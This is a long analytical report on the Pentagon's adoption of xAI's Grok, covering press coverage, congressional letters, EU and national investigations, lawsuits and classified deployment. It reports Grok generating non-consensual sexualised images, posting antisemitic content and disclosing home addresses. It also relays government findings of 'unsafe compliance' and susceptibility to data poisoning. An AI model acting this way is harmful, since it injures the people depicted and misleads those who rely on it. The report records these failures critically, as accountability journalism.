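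The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump had put no comparable framework in its place. He did keep some general duties, including testing, respect for civil liberties and the accountability of commanders. He left the details to later documents, including a governance policy due within 90 days, standard testing methods due within 120 days, and a classified annex.

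Trump's new requirements include one that agencies ensure no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House was mainly thinking of suppliers that might cut off access, but the rule also applies to the kind of changes xAI made to Grok. In 2025 xAI repeatedly changed Grok's behaviour by rewriting a few lines of its prompt, and a contract that enforced the rule would require the company to tell the Pentagon before making such changes.

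## How the press, campaigners and senators reacted to the timing

Many American readers learned of Hegseth's speech from an Associated Press story that linked it to the image scandal. Toropin and Klepper wrote that the announcement came "just days after" Grok had drawn a global outcry. They described the blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia and the new British investigation before most of Hegseth's plans. PBS ran the story, and public radio stations carried it in NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

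### How outlets framed the announcement

Bloomberg Government also linked the speech to the scandal, reporting that Hegseth had confirmed the plan "despite a global backlash". It took the visit as further evidence that Musk was back in favour at the White House. The technology site BGR made the timing the main subject of *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy* (2026). It thought the timing raised concerns about the government's commitment to AI safeguards, though it did not find the plan itself surprising.

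Other critics were blunter. Gizmodo's *'Star Trek Real'* introduced Grok as the chatbot people use for racist conspiracy theories, praise of Hitler and child sexual abuse material. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrote that none of this seemed to concern Hegseth much. It also said Grok would get "intimate access to reams of military data", which was more than Hegseth had promised.

Defense One made a different complaint, under the headline "Grok is in, ethics are out". Its reporter mentioned the sexualised images in a single clause and concentrated on the strategy, which left out the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI, a criticism that did not depend on the images.

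Conservative outlets mostly led with speed and reform. *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy* (Bluey, 2026), a Daily Signal article, focused on how the Pentagon takes years to do what SpaceX does in days or weeks. It gave Grok one sentence and did not mention the deepfake images. Townhall (2026) presented the integration of Grok as part of America's "technological supremacy". According to International Business Times UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026), Fox Business reported that both Grok and Gemini would reach every classified and unclassified network that month. Hegseth had given that timing only for Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil, so friendly coverage could also overstate Grok's access.

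The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth to partner with Musk's Grok for 'AI exploitation' in Pentagon* (2026) only partly fits this pattern. It opened with the partnership and the "AI-first" campaign, but about half of the article covered the images, the two blocks and the fines X might face in Britain. The newspaper also said Gemini and ChatGPT had generated sexualised images without a similar backlash, but gave no figures. In tests that Reuters reported in February, both chatbots declined the requests that Grok usually accepted.

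Semafor's *Pentagon adds Musk's Grok to its AI arsenal* (2026) treated the announcement as ordinary business. Hegseth had talked about "woke" AI, but in Semafor's view he was, like the leaders of many organisations, investing in every major model because a different one pulls ahead every few months.

Almost all of this coverage, including that of AP, BGR, Common Dreams, the Examiner and the Daily Signal, left out the agreement of 22 December. Chu (2025) had reported it for Fox News the day it was announced, in *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*. Readers who did not know about the agreement could easily assume that the Pentagon had chosen Grok in the middle of the scandal.

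### Testing "days after" against the dates

The Pentagon took five separate steps with xAI, and the public knew more about Grok's failures at each one.

| Pentagon step | Date | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with xAI | 14 July 2025 | The Hitler posts of six days earlier; bikini edits of women's photographs since May |
| Agreement to join GenAI.mil | 22 December 2025 | Also campaigners' August warning about deepfakes, and the home addresses reported early that month |
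| Hegseth's speech | 12 January 2026 | Also the surge of sexualised images, two national blocks and, the same day, Ofcom's investigation |
| Agreement on classified systems | Reported 23 February 2026 | Also estimates of 1.8 million to three million images, and the EU investigation |
| Launch on GenAI.mil | 31 August 2026 | Also the Canadian finding that the companies had not shown their safeguards worked |

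"Days after" is accurate for the speech but, if anything, understates the overlap, because the scandal was still going on. X announced its wider restriction on @Grok two days after the speech.

The phrase does not fit the agreement, which the Pentagon announced the day before xAI began adding the "Edit Image" button to X, six days before X says it started its crisis protocol, and nine days before the surge that the New York Times measured. Officials could not have considered the January images in December because most of them did not yet exist.

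Before signing, Pentagon officials could have weighed earlier reports about Grok, which a news search for its name would have turned up. People had been using it to undress women in images since the spring, and Futurism had shown in the first week of December that it gave out private home addresses. These episodes were much smaller than the January surge and did not make it certain.

Grok was not yet on the portal on 12 January, so Hegseth could also have postponed it, promised to look into the images, or left it out of his speech. Instead, he named a launch month. The criticism of the timing is therefore stronger as a criticism of that decision than as an account of how the Pentagon chose its suppliers. BGR's headline that the Pentagon "is integrating" Grok was also premature, since staff could not open it on GenAI.mil for another seven months.

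### Public Citizen's campaign

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, responded in a statement on 13 January. J.B. Branch, who works there on the accountability of large technology companies, called the use of Grok at the Pentagon "a national security disgrace" and argued that a system that cannot meet basic safety standards should not get classified data. Branch assumed that Grok itself would run on a classified network, which Hegseth had not said. Six weeks later, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that a defence official had confirmed such an agreement to Axios.

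Public Citizen had been trying to get Grok out of the government since the previous summer. Its *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), a letter of 2 February co-signed by 29 other organisations, followed letters in August and October 2025. The letter, addressed to Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), relied on the administration's own rules. OMB guidance requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks, and a Trump executive order requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The signatories asked Vought to suspend Grok under the 42-cent deal, investigate how agencies had approved it, and publish any safety tests. Suspending that deal would not by itself have stopped the Pentagon from using Grok, because the Pentagon had a separate agreement with xAI.

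Branch (2026) made the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, published on 18 February by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He argued that the scandal was foreseeable because Musk had cut X's moderation staff after buying the company, Grok's image tool had produced non-consensual sexual pictures as early as August 2024, and Musk had invited users in February 2025 to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post". Branch contrasted the foreign governments investigating or blocking Grok with a US federal government expanding its use. He concluded that Washington was putting speed, political alignment and closeness to a supplier ahead of managing risk, and that this would make it harder to persuade other countries to follow American ideas on AI.

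Branch's best evidence came from outside the Pentagon. The Department of Energy was trying out Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which handles nuclear weapons safety, while the department's inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". The department had plainly started using Grok before it finished its checks. Branch was wrong that Malaysia and Indonesia had restricted X altogether. They had blocked only Grok, and both had restored it by 1 February. He also described all three million images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate as non-consensual, although its researchers had not measured consent.

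### What the senators asked

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, and five Democratic colleagues wrote to Hegseth on 9 February (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026). Their letter cites NPR's copy of the AP story as its source for the announcement. The senators mentioned the sexualised images, but the accompanying press release, *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense's Use of AI*, led with Grok's antisemitic posts of 2025. So their objection did not depend on what had happened in the days before the speech.

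Elizabeth Warren had questioned the original contract in September 2025, and she wrote again after the agreement on classified systems. Her letter is dated 15 March, and her office released it the next day, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI's Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026) noted. Warren (2026) cited the image estimates and the private Grok chats that had appeared in Google results, but she based much of her case on press reports that federal officials had warned about Grok internally.

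| Subject | Ossoff and colleagues, 9 February | Warren, 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Had the Pentagon reviewed Grok's past incidents before the speech, or compared it with other models? | Had Grok gone through the usual test and evaluation, and what did that involve? |
| Known faults | How would the Pentagon keep Grok from producing antisemitic, racist or sexual content? | Had it required fixes for the concerns that officials had raised? |
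| Data | How would it protect service members' data, and could X, SpaceX or others see prompts and answers? | What would prevent leaks of secret information and attacks on the model? |
| Use | What rules governed AI in the department, and would they change? | How would Grok enter classified and critical operational systems, and what would prevent targeting errors? |
| Documents | None requested | The agreement, and all communications about it with Musk, his representatives and xAI's staff |
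| Deadline | 2 March | 30 March |

Ossoff addressed the timing most directly when he asked about past incidents, but for some of them he asked about the wrong date. The Pentagon could have examined the Hitler posts before it signed the December agreement, and by 12 January it had already committed itself. The January surge was the only incident it could not have reviewed before signing.

No public reply to either letter has appeared. The Pentagon may have answered privately, since it said in 2025 that it responds to members of Congress directly. But on 6 July, Warren (2026) complained of the Pentagon's "continued refusal" to give Congress or the public answers about its AI contracts. She also asked how xAI's February terms differed from those that eight companies, including SpaceX, had accepted in May, which suggests that the Pentagon had not sent her the agreement she requested in March.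 All seven senators belonged to the minority party, so they could ask for documents but could not compel the Pentagon to hand them over.

According to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon's use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026), groups of House members had pressed both Musk and the Pentagon, and xAI told lawmakers that an "unintended update" had caused the antisemitic posts. This explanation did not address the version of Grok the military would get.

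### Does the public Grok predict the government version?

Branch inferred from Grok's record on X that it would be unsafe at the Pentagon. The inference has some basis, because Grok on X and Grok for Government come from the same company and family of models. DefenseScoop described the government version as an xAI frontier model "tailored for federal use". Grok's recent public failures were also mostly failures to refuse requests, and they occurred in such different tasks that a bug in one feature is unlikely to explain them.

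The best reply is that the harm in January depended heavily on X, where any user could give @Grok a stranger's photograph and Grok would publicly post the result beneath it. On GenAI.mil, Grok for Government answers employees inside a closed system. DefenseScoop's list of features from the Pentagon's August announcement includes reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks", but not image editing. xAI can also give the government version its own prompt and filters.

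This reply largely answers the fear of another flood of sexual deepfakes. It does not answer the worry that Grok complies too readily with requests, because a closed network limits who can use a model but does not change how the model responds. Only tests of the government version could show whether xAI's tailoring had made Grok more careful, and the Pentagon appears to have published none. Its officials have tended to point to the security grade instead. *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reported that when NOTUS asked whether staff could use the portal's new version of ChatGPT for work such as targeting or intelligence analysis, an official did not address those uses and cited its IL5 certification, which concerns only the protection of data.

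In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, an essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Branch argued that other models' faults do not excuse Grok's. He is right if Grok falls below a minimum that every supplier must meet. If Grok meets that minimum, a buyer has to compare it with other models, and Ossoff's question about whether the Pentagon had done so is more useful. Branch proposed only that agencies suspend Grok during a full review, and he argued that a pause presupposes no wrongdoing. The Pentagon could easily have done this in January, before its staff could use Grok.

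### Private addresses and military data

Critics also argued that a chatbot that gives out private information should not have access to sensitive data. BGR suggested that X's incomplete fixes could make people anxious about how Grok would handle that data, and Warren warned that a leak could expose military plans and endanger troops.

Grok's disclosure of home addresses is poor evidence for this, because Grok found the addresses on the open web. The exposed Grok chats are more relevant, but they resulted from a badly designed share button on the consumer website, and a buyer can infer little from that about a separate system that has to meet the Pentagon's data rules.

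Ossoff and his colleagues asked a better question, about who would be able to see what staff typed. SpaceX had just acquired xAI, so a large defence contractor now owned the company whose model might process Pentagon documents, possibly including documents about SpaceX's competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, a Fortune article on the August launch, reported that the military version of ChatGPT would keep data within its own environment and that OpenAI would not train models on it, but reported no such assurance for Grok. The Grok contract may well contain one, but the public cannot read it.

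The address test is more relevant to misuse by the Pentagon's own staff, who might look up a colleague's home address if Grok could search personnel files. File permissions would prevent that more reliably than a model's refusals, and would be just as necessary with Gemini or ChatGPT.

### A reward for a company under investigation

On the day of the speech, Ofcom opened its investigation of X, which xAI then owned. Branch argued in his Yale essay that federal use of a product "carries expressive weight" because it signals to other governments and companies that Washington considers the risks tolerable. Semafor was more relaxed about the decision, but expected the Pentagon's "plug" to help Grok's business service, launched only a month earlier, to grow.

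Ofcom, however, had not yet reached a finding, and it was investigating whether X had protected people in Britain, which has little to do with a closed American government system. The Pentagon had not singled out xAI in July 2025 either. Axios reported that it announced awards to three competitors the same day. The agreement Hegseth confirmed in January predated the investigation, and cancelling it because a foreign regulator had opened a case would have given that regulator a say in American military purchasing.

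Branch's reasoning also weakens the case for calling the admission a reward. He defended suspension by arguing that purchasing decisions are assessments of risk and that a pause would not be a punishment. By the same logic, admitting Grok was not in itself a reward. He can reasonably answer that a decision may send a message whatever the reasons behind it. That answer applies best to the way the decision was announced, which the Pentagon chose freely. Hegseth presented Grok at Musk's own company, after an introduction by Musk, and did not mention the images. The CDAO could have added Grok to the portal with a routine notice, which would have benefited xAI much less.

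### Musk's political ties

The remaining charge is that the Pentagon chose Grok because Elon Musk owns it. In a later statement announcing its own investigation, Public Citizen called the government's adoption of Grok "Trump cronyism at its worst". Musk had spent a record $290 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, according to Common Dreams, and had then led DOGE. There is also some evidence that the White House intervened directly in civilian procurement. BGR, citing Wired, wrote that the White House demanded Grok's approval in August 2025 after GSA officials removed it from their purchasing schedule, and Common Dreams quoted the reported instruction to roll it out "ASAP".

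The evidence about the Pentagon itself is more mixed. xAI won its contract in July 2025, only weeks after Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's government work. Musk had responded by suggesting that he would retire the Dragon capsule, NASA's main way of carrying astronauts to and from the International Space Station, as Fortune (2025) recalled. His companies had received more than $38 billion in government contracts over the years, so the government had reasons other than friendship to keep working with him. xAI was also treated less well than a supplier with decisive political backing might have expected. Google reached GenAI.mil before xAI had signed its agreement, and when Grok arrived, seven months late, it went live on the same day as ChatGPT, according to Lopez.

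Another possible explanation is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios reported in February that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude on its classified systems because Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Hegseth's January remark about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" turned out to be aimed at Anthropic. On this account, xAI gained from accepting terms that Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI and Google later joined it on the classified networks without any tie to Musk.

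Both explanations could be true. The need to replace Anthropic explains the February agreement well, but not xAI's July 2025 contract. Anthropic also won a contract then, and xAI was a late addition, according to a former Pentagon official. Musk's standing with Trump could explain why Hegseth gave the speech where he did, and perhaps why xAI was included in the group. The emails and meeting notes that Warren requested in March would be much better evidence than the timing, but the Pentagon has not made them public.

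## From 26 January 2026: the EU investigation and action in other countries

The European Commission opened its formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Hegseth's speech. It had already ordered X to keep documents about the chatbot, and some early reports wrongly described that order, or an older case against X, as an investigation of the images. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no findings on Grok. In the United States, state governments began acting against xAI within two days of the speech, while the Pentagon went ahead with its plans for the company's model.

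### What the EU had done by 12 January

The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. It had questioned X about Grok months before the images spread. Its January press release, reprinted by the South African news site IT-Online, dates a request for information to 19 September and says it included questions about the antisemitic posts of mid-2025. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) dates the questions to November and adds that X replied in December and that officials were still studying the answers in January.

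French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, calling them "manifestly illegal", and asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the DSA. Three days later the Commission called the images unlawful and appalling. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, said the same week that it was consulting the Commission. X has its EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator is its national supervisor under the DSA.

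On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. This extended an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. In GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had doubts about X's compliance and needed access to the documents if it asked for them. He said the order did not open a new formal investigation. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said of X and xAI, "If they don't act, we will."

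When Hegseth spoke on 12 January, the EU had secured evidence and made a threat but had not yet opened an investigation into the images. A report from those days on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website nevertheless listed Brussels among the cities where the deepfake tool had prompted investigations. The Commission did have an open case against X, but it dated from December 2023 and was not about the images. The Centre's *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images* (2026) carries a later report with the correct date for the Grok case.

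### The duties X may have breached

The DSA puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X reports 115.1 million. These platforms must look for and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread widely through their services. Like Ofcom in Britain, the Commission is judging the company's precautions and does not have to rule on each picture.

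The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two suspected failures. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. X may also have launched those functions without first writing a separate risk report on them and sending it to the Commission. X must do this when a new function has a critical impact on the platform's risks.

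The charge about the missing report looks easier to prove than the charge that X's safeguards were inadequate. The adequacy of the safeguards is a matter of judgement, and X can point to what it changed in January. But adding a filter later does not fix a failure to send a report that was due before launch. If X never sent one, the remaining dispute would be whether Grok's functions were important enough to require it.

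Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) offers some support for both charges in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. The reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", and xAI had rated sexualised deepfakes similarly in the privacy assessment that Canada's commissioner examined. The annual reports are separate from the report due before a launch, so her finding does not prove that X failed to send that one.

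Vergnolle also argues that Grok comes in three variants and that each is either part of X or a "related system" that X should have assessed. Much depends on this for the separate website and app, where the most graphic images appeared. The Commission's announcement speaks of Grok's functions within X. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which shows that a chatbot can come under the strictest DSA rules in its own right, but Grok's website is not on its list of designated services. Unless the Commission accepts an argument like Vergnolle's, those images may fall outside the case. (She overstates one figure, treating the estimate of 23,000 images of children as a minimum count of abuse material.)

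### From opening to fine

Once it opens a case, the Commission can continue gathering evidence through requests for information, interviews and inspections. It also takes over the case from national DSA regulators, although the Irish regulator remains associated with it. If the Commission thinks the evidence shows a breach, it issues preliminary findings. The company may then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Commission most recently set out these steps in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A final decision can include a fine of up to 6 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

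The Commission can also end a case by accepting binding commitments from the company, and it can impose interim measures while a case is running. In January it said it might impose such measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments". It had been more forceful with TikTok in April 2024, announcing on the day it opened a case that it intended to impose interim measures over the TikTok Lite app. TikTok suspended the disputed functions within two days. X had announced its main restriction on @Grok twelve days before the Commission opened the case against it, which made interim measures harder to justify, even though tests still showed gaps.

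The European Commission keeps a public list of its DSA actions. The version of 6 November 2026 shows how long comparable cases have taken:

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, design and transparency | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 |
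| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 |
| Pornhub | 27 May 2025 | 26 March 2026 | None listed |
| X, Grok | 26 January 2026 | None listed | None listed |

On 3 December Vergnolle wrote of the outcome of the Grok case as still to come. The case had then gone just over ten months without preliminary findings. The Commission took between seven and fifteen months to issue them in the other cases that reached that stage, but it had promised to treat this one "as a matter of priority". The three fines in the table came 19 to 28 months after the cases opened. At that pace a fine over Grok, if there is one, would come between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028. The order to keep documents expires at the end of 2026, so the Commission will probably have to extend it again.

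Vergnolle writes that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less. The US government fiercely criticised the December 2025 fine against X, which was the first under the law. This may have made the Commission more careful with X, but the dates don't show it, and the Commission's findings against Meta on 3 December 2026 suggest that it is still willing to act against large American companies.

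### The older case against X

The case that the Commission opened in December 2023 has split into two parts, one of which ended with the €120 million fine. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, explains that the Commission based the fine on three failures. X's use of the blue checkmark misled people about which accounts were certified, and the other two failures concerned advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

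The other part, which is still open, covers how X handles reports of illegal content, what it does to limit such content, and the risks of its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. On 26 January the Commission widened this part to include X's plan to switch to a recommender based on Grok. The Commission is therefore examining Grok both as an image generator and as a system that may decide how widely posts are seen. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* called the proceedings potentially one of the first major tests of how the DSA applies to generative AI built into a platform.

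In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan for responding to the fine of December 2025, which was separate from any settlement over the images (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to improve its advertising archive and give eligible researchers free access to public data within six months. The Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points for X to follow.

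### The EU ban on undressing software

While the investigation continued, the EU amended its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate areas, or of the person in sexually explicit acts, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that the ban covers general chatbots as well as apps built to digitally undress people, but exempts systems with adequate technical safeguards.

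The ban could close the gap the DSA left for Grok, because it applies to an AI system whether or not it is part of a large platform. But like the new British offence, it may not cover pictures of women in bikinis. National authorities enforce it (in Germany, the Federal Network Agency), so xAI could face more scrutiny in some countries than in others. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission was also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they kept such apps from spreading on their platforms. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

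### Criminal and privacy cases in France and Ireland

The Commission's case displaced only national enforcement of the DSA. Prosecutors and data protection authorities kept their own powers, and they went furthest in France. On 3 February, Paris prosecutors searched X's offices with a cybercrime unit and Europol, the EU's police agency. Their investigation had begun before Grok's images appeared, and it first covered alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. They later added Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes.

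The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not appear. The prosecutors said they had noted the absence of the people summoned and that it did not prevent them from continuing. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. A case based on that suspicion would depend on Musk's intent, which the Commission does not need to establish. The suspicion is so far unproven, and Musk's enthusiasm for bikini pictures in January has more innocent explanations.

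Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data in this way, built privacy protection into the tool and assessed the likely effects beforehand. The inquiry appears to have produced no decision yet. Irish police had 200 Grok-related investigations by mid-January and 244 by 3 March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Those investigations could lead to prosecutions of the people who requested the images.

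### Canada's finding and Japan's request

Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion before the European authorities did, finding on 11 June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. He cannot impose fines under that law, which made it easier for X and xAI to refuse to suspend Grok Imagine. On 10 January, the government had ruled out banning X. In the spring, members of parliament amended a criminal justice bill to cover AI-generated images that are sexual or "nearly nude", which addresses bikini images more directly than the European ban does. They rejected a proposal to add images of people in transparent swimwear or covered in blood or bruises.

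Japan had even less leverage over X. Its Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January, asked for improvements and gave it written questions. A week later the company had not replied. The government could have issued formal guidance under its AI law, but the law carries no penalties.

### American states and private lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on 14 January, two days after Hegseth's speech, that he was investigating whether xAI had broken state law. He called the "avalanche of reports" about the images shocking. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop letting people generate sexual deepfakes. A month later, news broke of the Pentagon's agreement to use Grok in classified systems. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, when Grok had been on GenAI.mil for more than two months.

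State and federal officials were thus treating the company very differently, but they faced different legal questions. The states were enforcing laws that protect consumers and children from the public product, and they have no say in what the Pentagon buys. Their cases may still produce evidence relevant to the Pentagon. Warren could only ask for documents about Grok, whereas a plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can usually obtain a company's internal records through the court. The Washington Post has already reported on some internal documents. According to those documents, which Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

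Besides St. Clair's suit in New York, xAI faces several cases over the images:

- Three teenagers from Tennessee sued on 16 March, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They want damages and an immediate order stopping Grok from making such images.
- The city of Baltimore sued on 25 March, arguing that xAI had violated consumer protection law.
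- A lawsuit reported in September accuses xAI of having trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

The unproven allegation about training goes well beyond the earlier complaints. A company cannot remove what a model has learned from illegal pictures as easily as it can add a missing filter, and possessing such pictures is itself a crime. Another complaint says that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", which Reuters' comparison of Grok with other chatbots could help to prove.

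None of these lawsuits appears to have reached a final judgment by early December 2026, and California has apparently not announced the result of its investigation. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing. That is almost four times the EU's fine against X and more than twice the maximum value of xAI's original Pentagon contract.

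## February to December 2026: what access Grok received

Grok was running on the Pentagon's classified systems before ordinary staff could use it on the GenAI.mil portal. xAI had signed an agreement for classified use by 23 February 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn statement filed on 15 June that a government version of Grok was running in the Maven Smart System, software that helps the military find and rank targets. Staff could not use Grok on GenAI.mil until 31 August. Almost all public information about the classified work comes from anonymous officials or filings in a pollution lawsuit, so it is unclear when Grok began helping with targeting and how much it contributed.

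### The terms for classified work

Until February, Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the systems where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations, Axios reported. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard to exclude two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and the development of fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the standard without these exclusions.

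The dispute with Anthropic strengthened xAI's position. Hegseth was about to give Anthropic's chief executive an ultimatum, and the Pentagon was threatening to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it kept its safeguards. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating over classified work, and xAI was then the only company known to have signed for classified systems on the Pentagon's terms. But defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether xAI could fully replace it or how long that would take.

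Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the agreement. Outsiders do not know which networks it covers, what tests Grok had to pass, or whether xAI must warn the Pentagon before rewriting the model's instructions. xAI often rewrote the public version's instructions in 2025.

Axios also listed Grok among the models already available in the military's unclassified systems. Four days later, a Pentagon spokesman said the department was still looking forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, so Axios cannot have meant that system. Grok may have been available on another unclassified system, but no public account appears to name one.

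### The warnings inside the government

Officials in several parts of the government had raised concerns about Grok before the deal. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026) reported these concerns, relying mostly on unnamed people familiar with the reviews. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, had carried out the earliest review with a reported date.

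| Who raised concerns | When | What they objected to |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA, in a classified review of several language models | November 2024 | Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not |
| The Pentagon's CDAO | Under the Biden administration | The sources of Grok's training data were hard to trace, its safeguards were weak, it did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, and xAI had done too little testing by attacking its own model |
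| The Pentagon's responsible AI team, led by Matthew Johnson | Before he left in mid-February 2026 | Grok's safety, and whether it fitted government ethics and standards |
| A GSA team studying AI | By February 2026 | A "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" |
| People who had reviewed Grok in the government setting | In "recent testing" | Grok was more open than other models to data poisoning |

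The NSA's review deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. It is also the oldest of the dated evidence on the list. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so the NSA must have examined an earlier model than any the military could have received a year later. Nobody has published the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the security problems were in the model, the company's systems or both.

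The GSA team's finding is more recent and fits Grok's public record of repeatedly complying with requests it should have refused. "Unguarded configurations" presumably means the model without extra filters. Customers can add filters, so the finding does not show that a properly protected government version would fail, but it implies that the Pentagon should not rely on Grok itself to refuse. The GSA had cleared Grok 4 for civilian agencies the previous September, but five months later Grok was still missing from USAi, the GSA's platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. Officials had been told to add xAI's logo to the site anyway, though it offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official behind the 42-cent deal, replied that the agency evaluated every model rigorously and had followed its established procedures with xAI.

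Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model depends on with manipulated, biased or inaccurate material. It is a particular concern with Grok because xAI had promised the Pentagon live posts from X. The Journal did not report how the reviewers had measured the weakness or which version they had tested.

Johnson's departure is better evidence about the department than about Grok. According to the Journal's sources, he left partly because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI. He referred the newspaper to a public post in which he praised his team and wrote that it had been "continually faced with impossible situations", but did not name a model.

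Some officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games. But Gregory Allen, who once worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy and is now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, did not think Grok and Claude were "peers in performance" across everything the department needed.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell did not address any of these warnings in his reply. He called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department would deploy Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". Musk and xAI did not respond. The warnings came from separate offices and are consistent with one another, so they are hard to dismiss as one official's dislike of Musk. However, only one newspaper reported them, without publishing the underlying documents, and the Pentagon may have fixed some of the problems without announcing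 it.

### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). One was SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. The others were OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, quotes the Pentagon's plan to use these systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7 to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Level 6 covers Secret information, and Level 7 presumably covers material above Secret.

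The new agreements may have changed the scale of Grok's use. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, the department was already using tools from SpaceX and OpenAI in military scenarios, and the agreements allowed it to extend them to everyday operations. The Examiner did not identify the scenarios. xAI was also no longer the Pentagon's obvious substitute for Anthropic, since its largest competitors could now supply the same networks.

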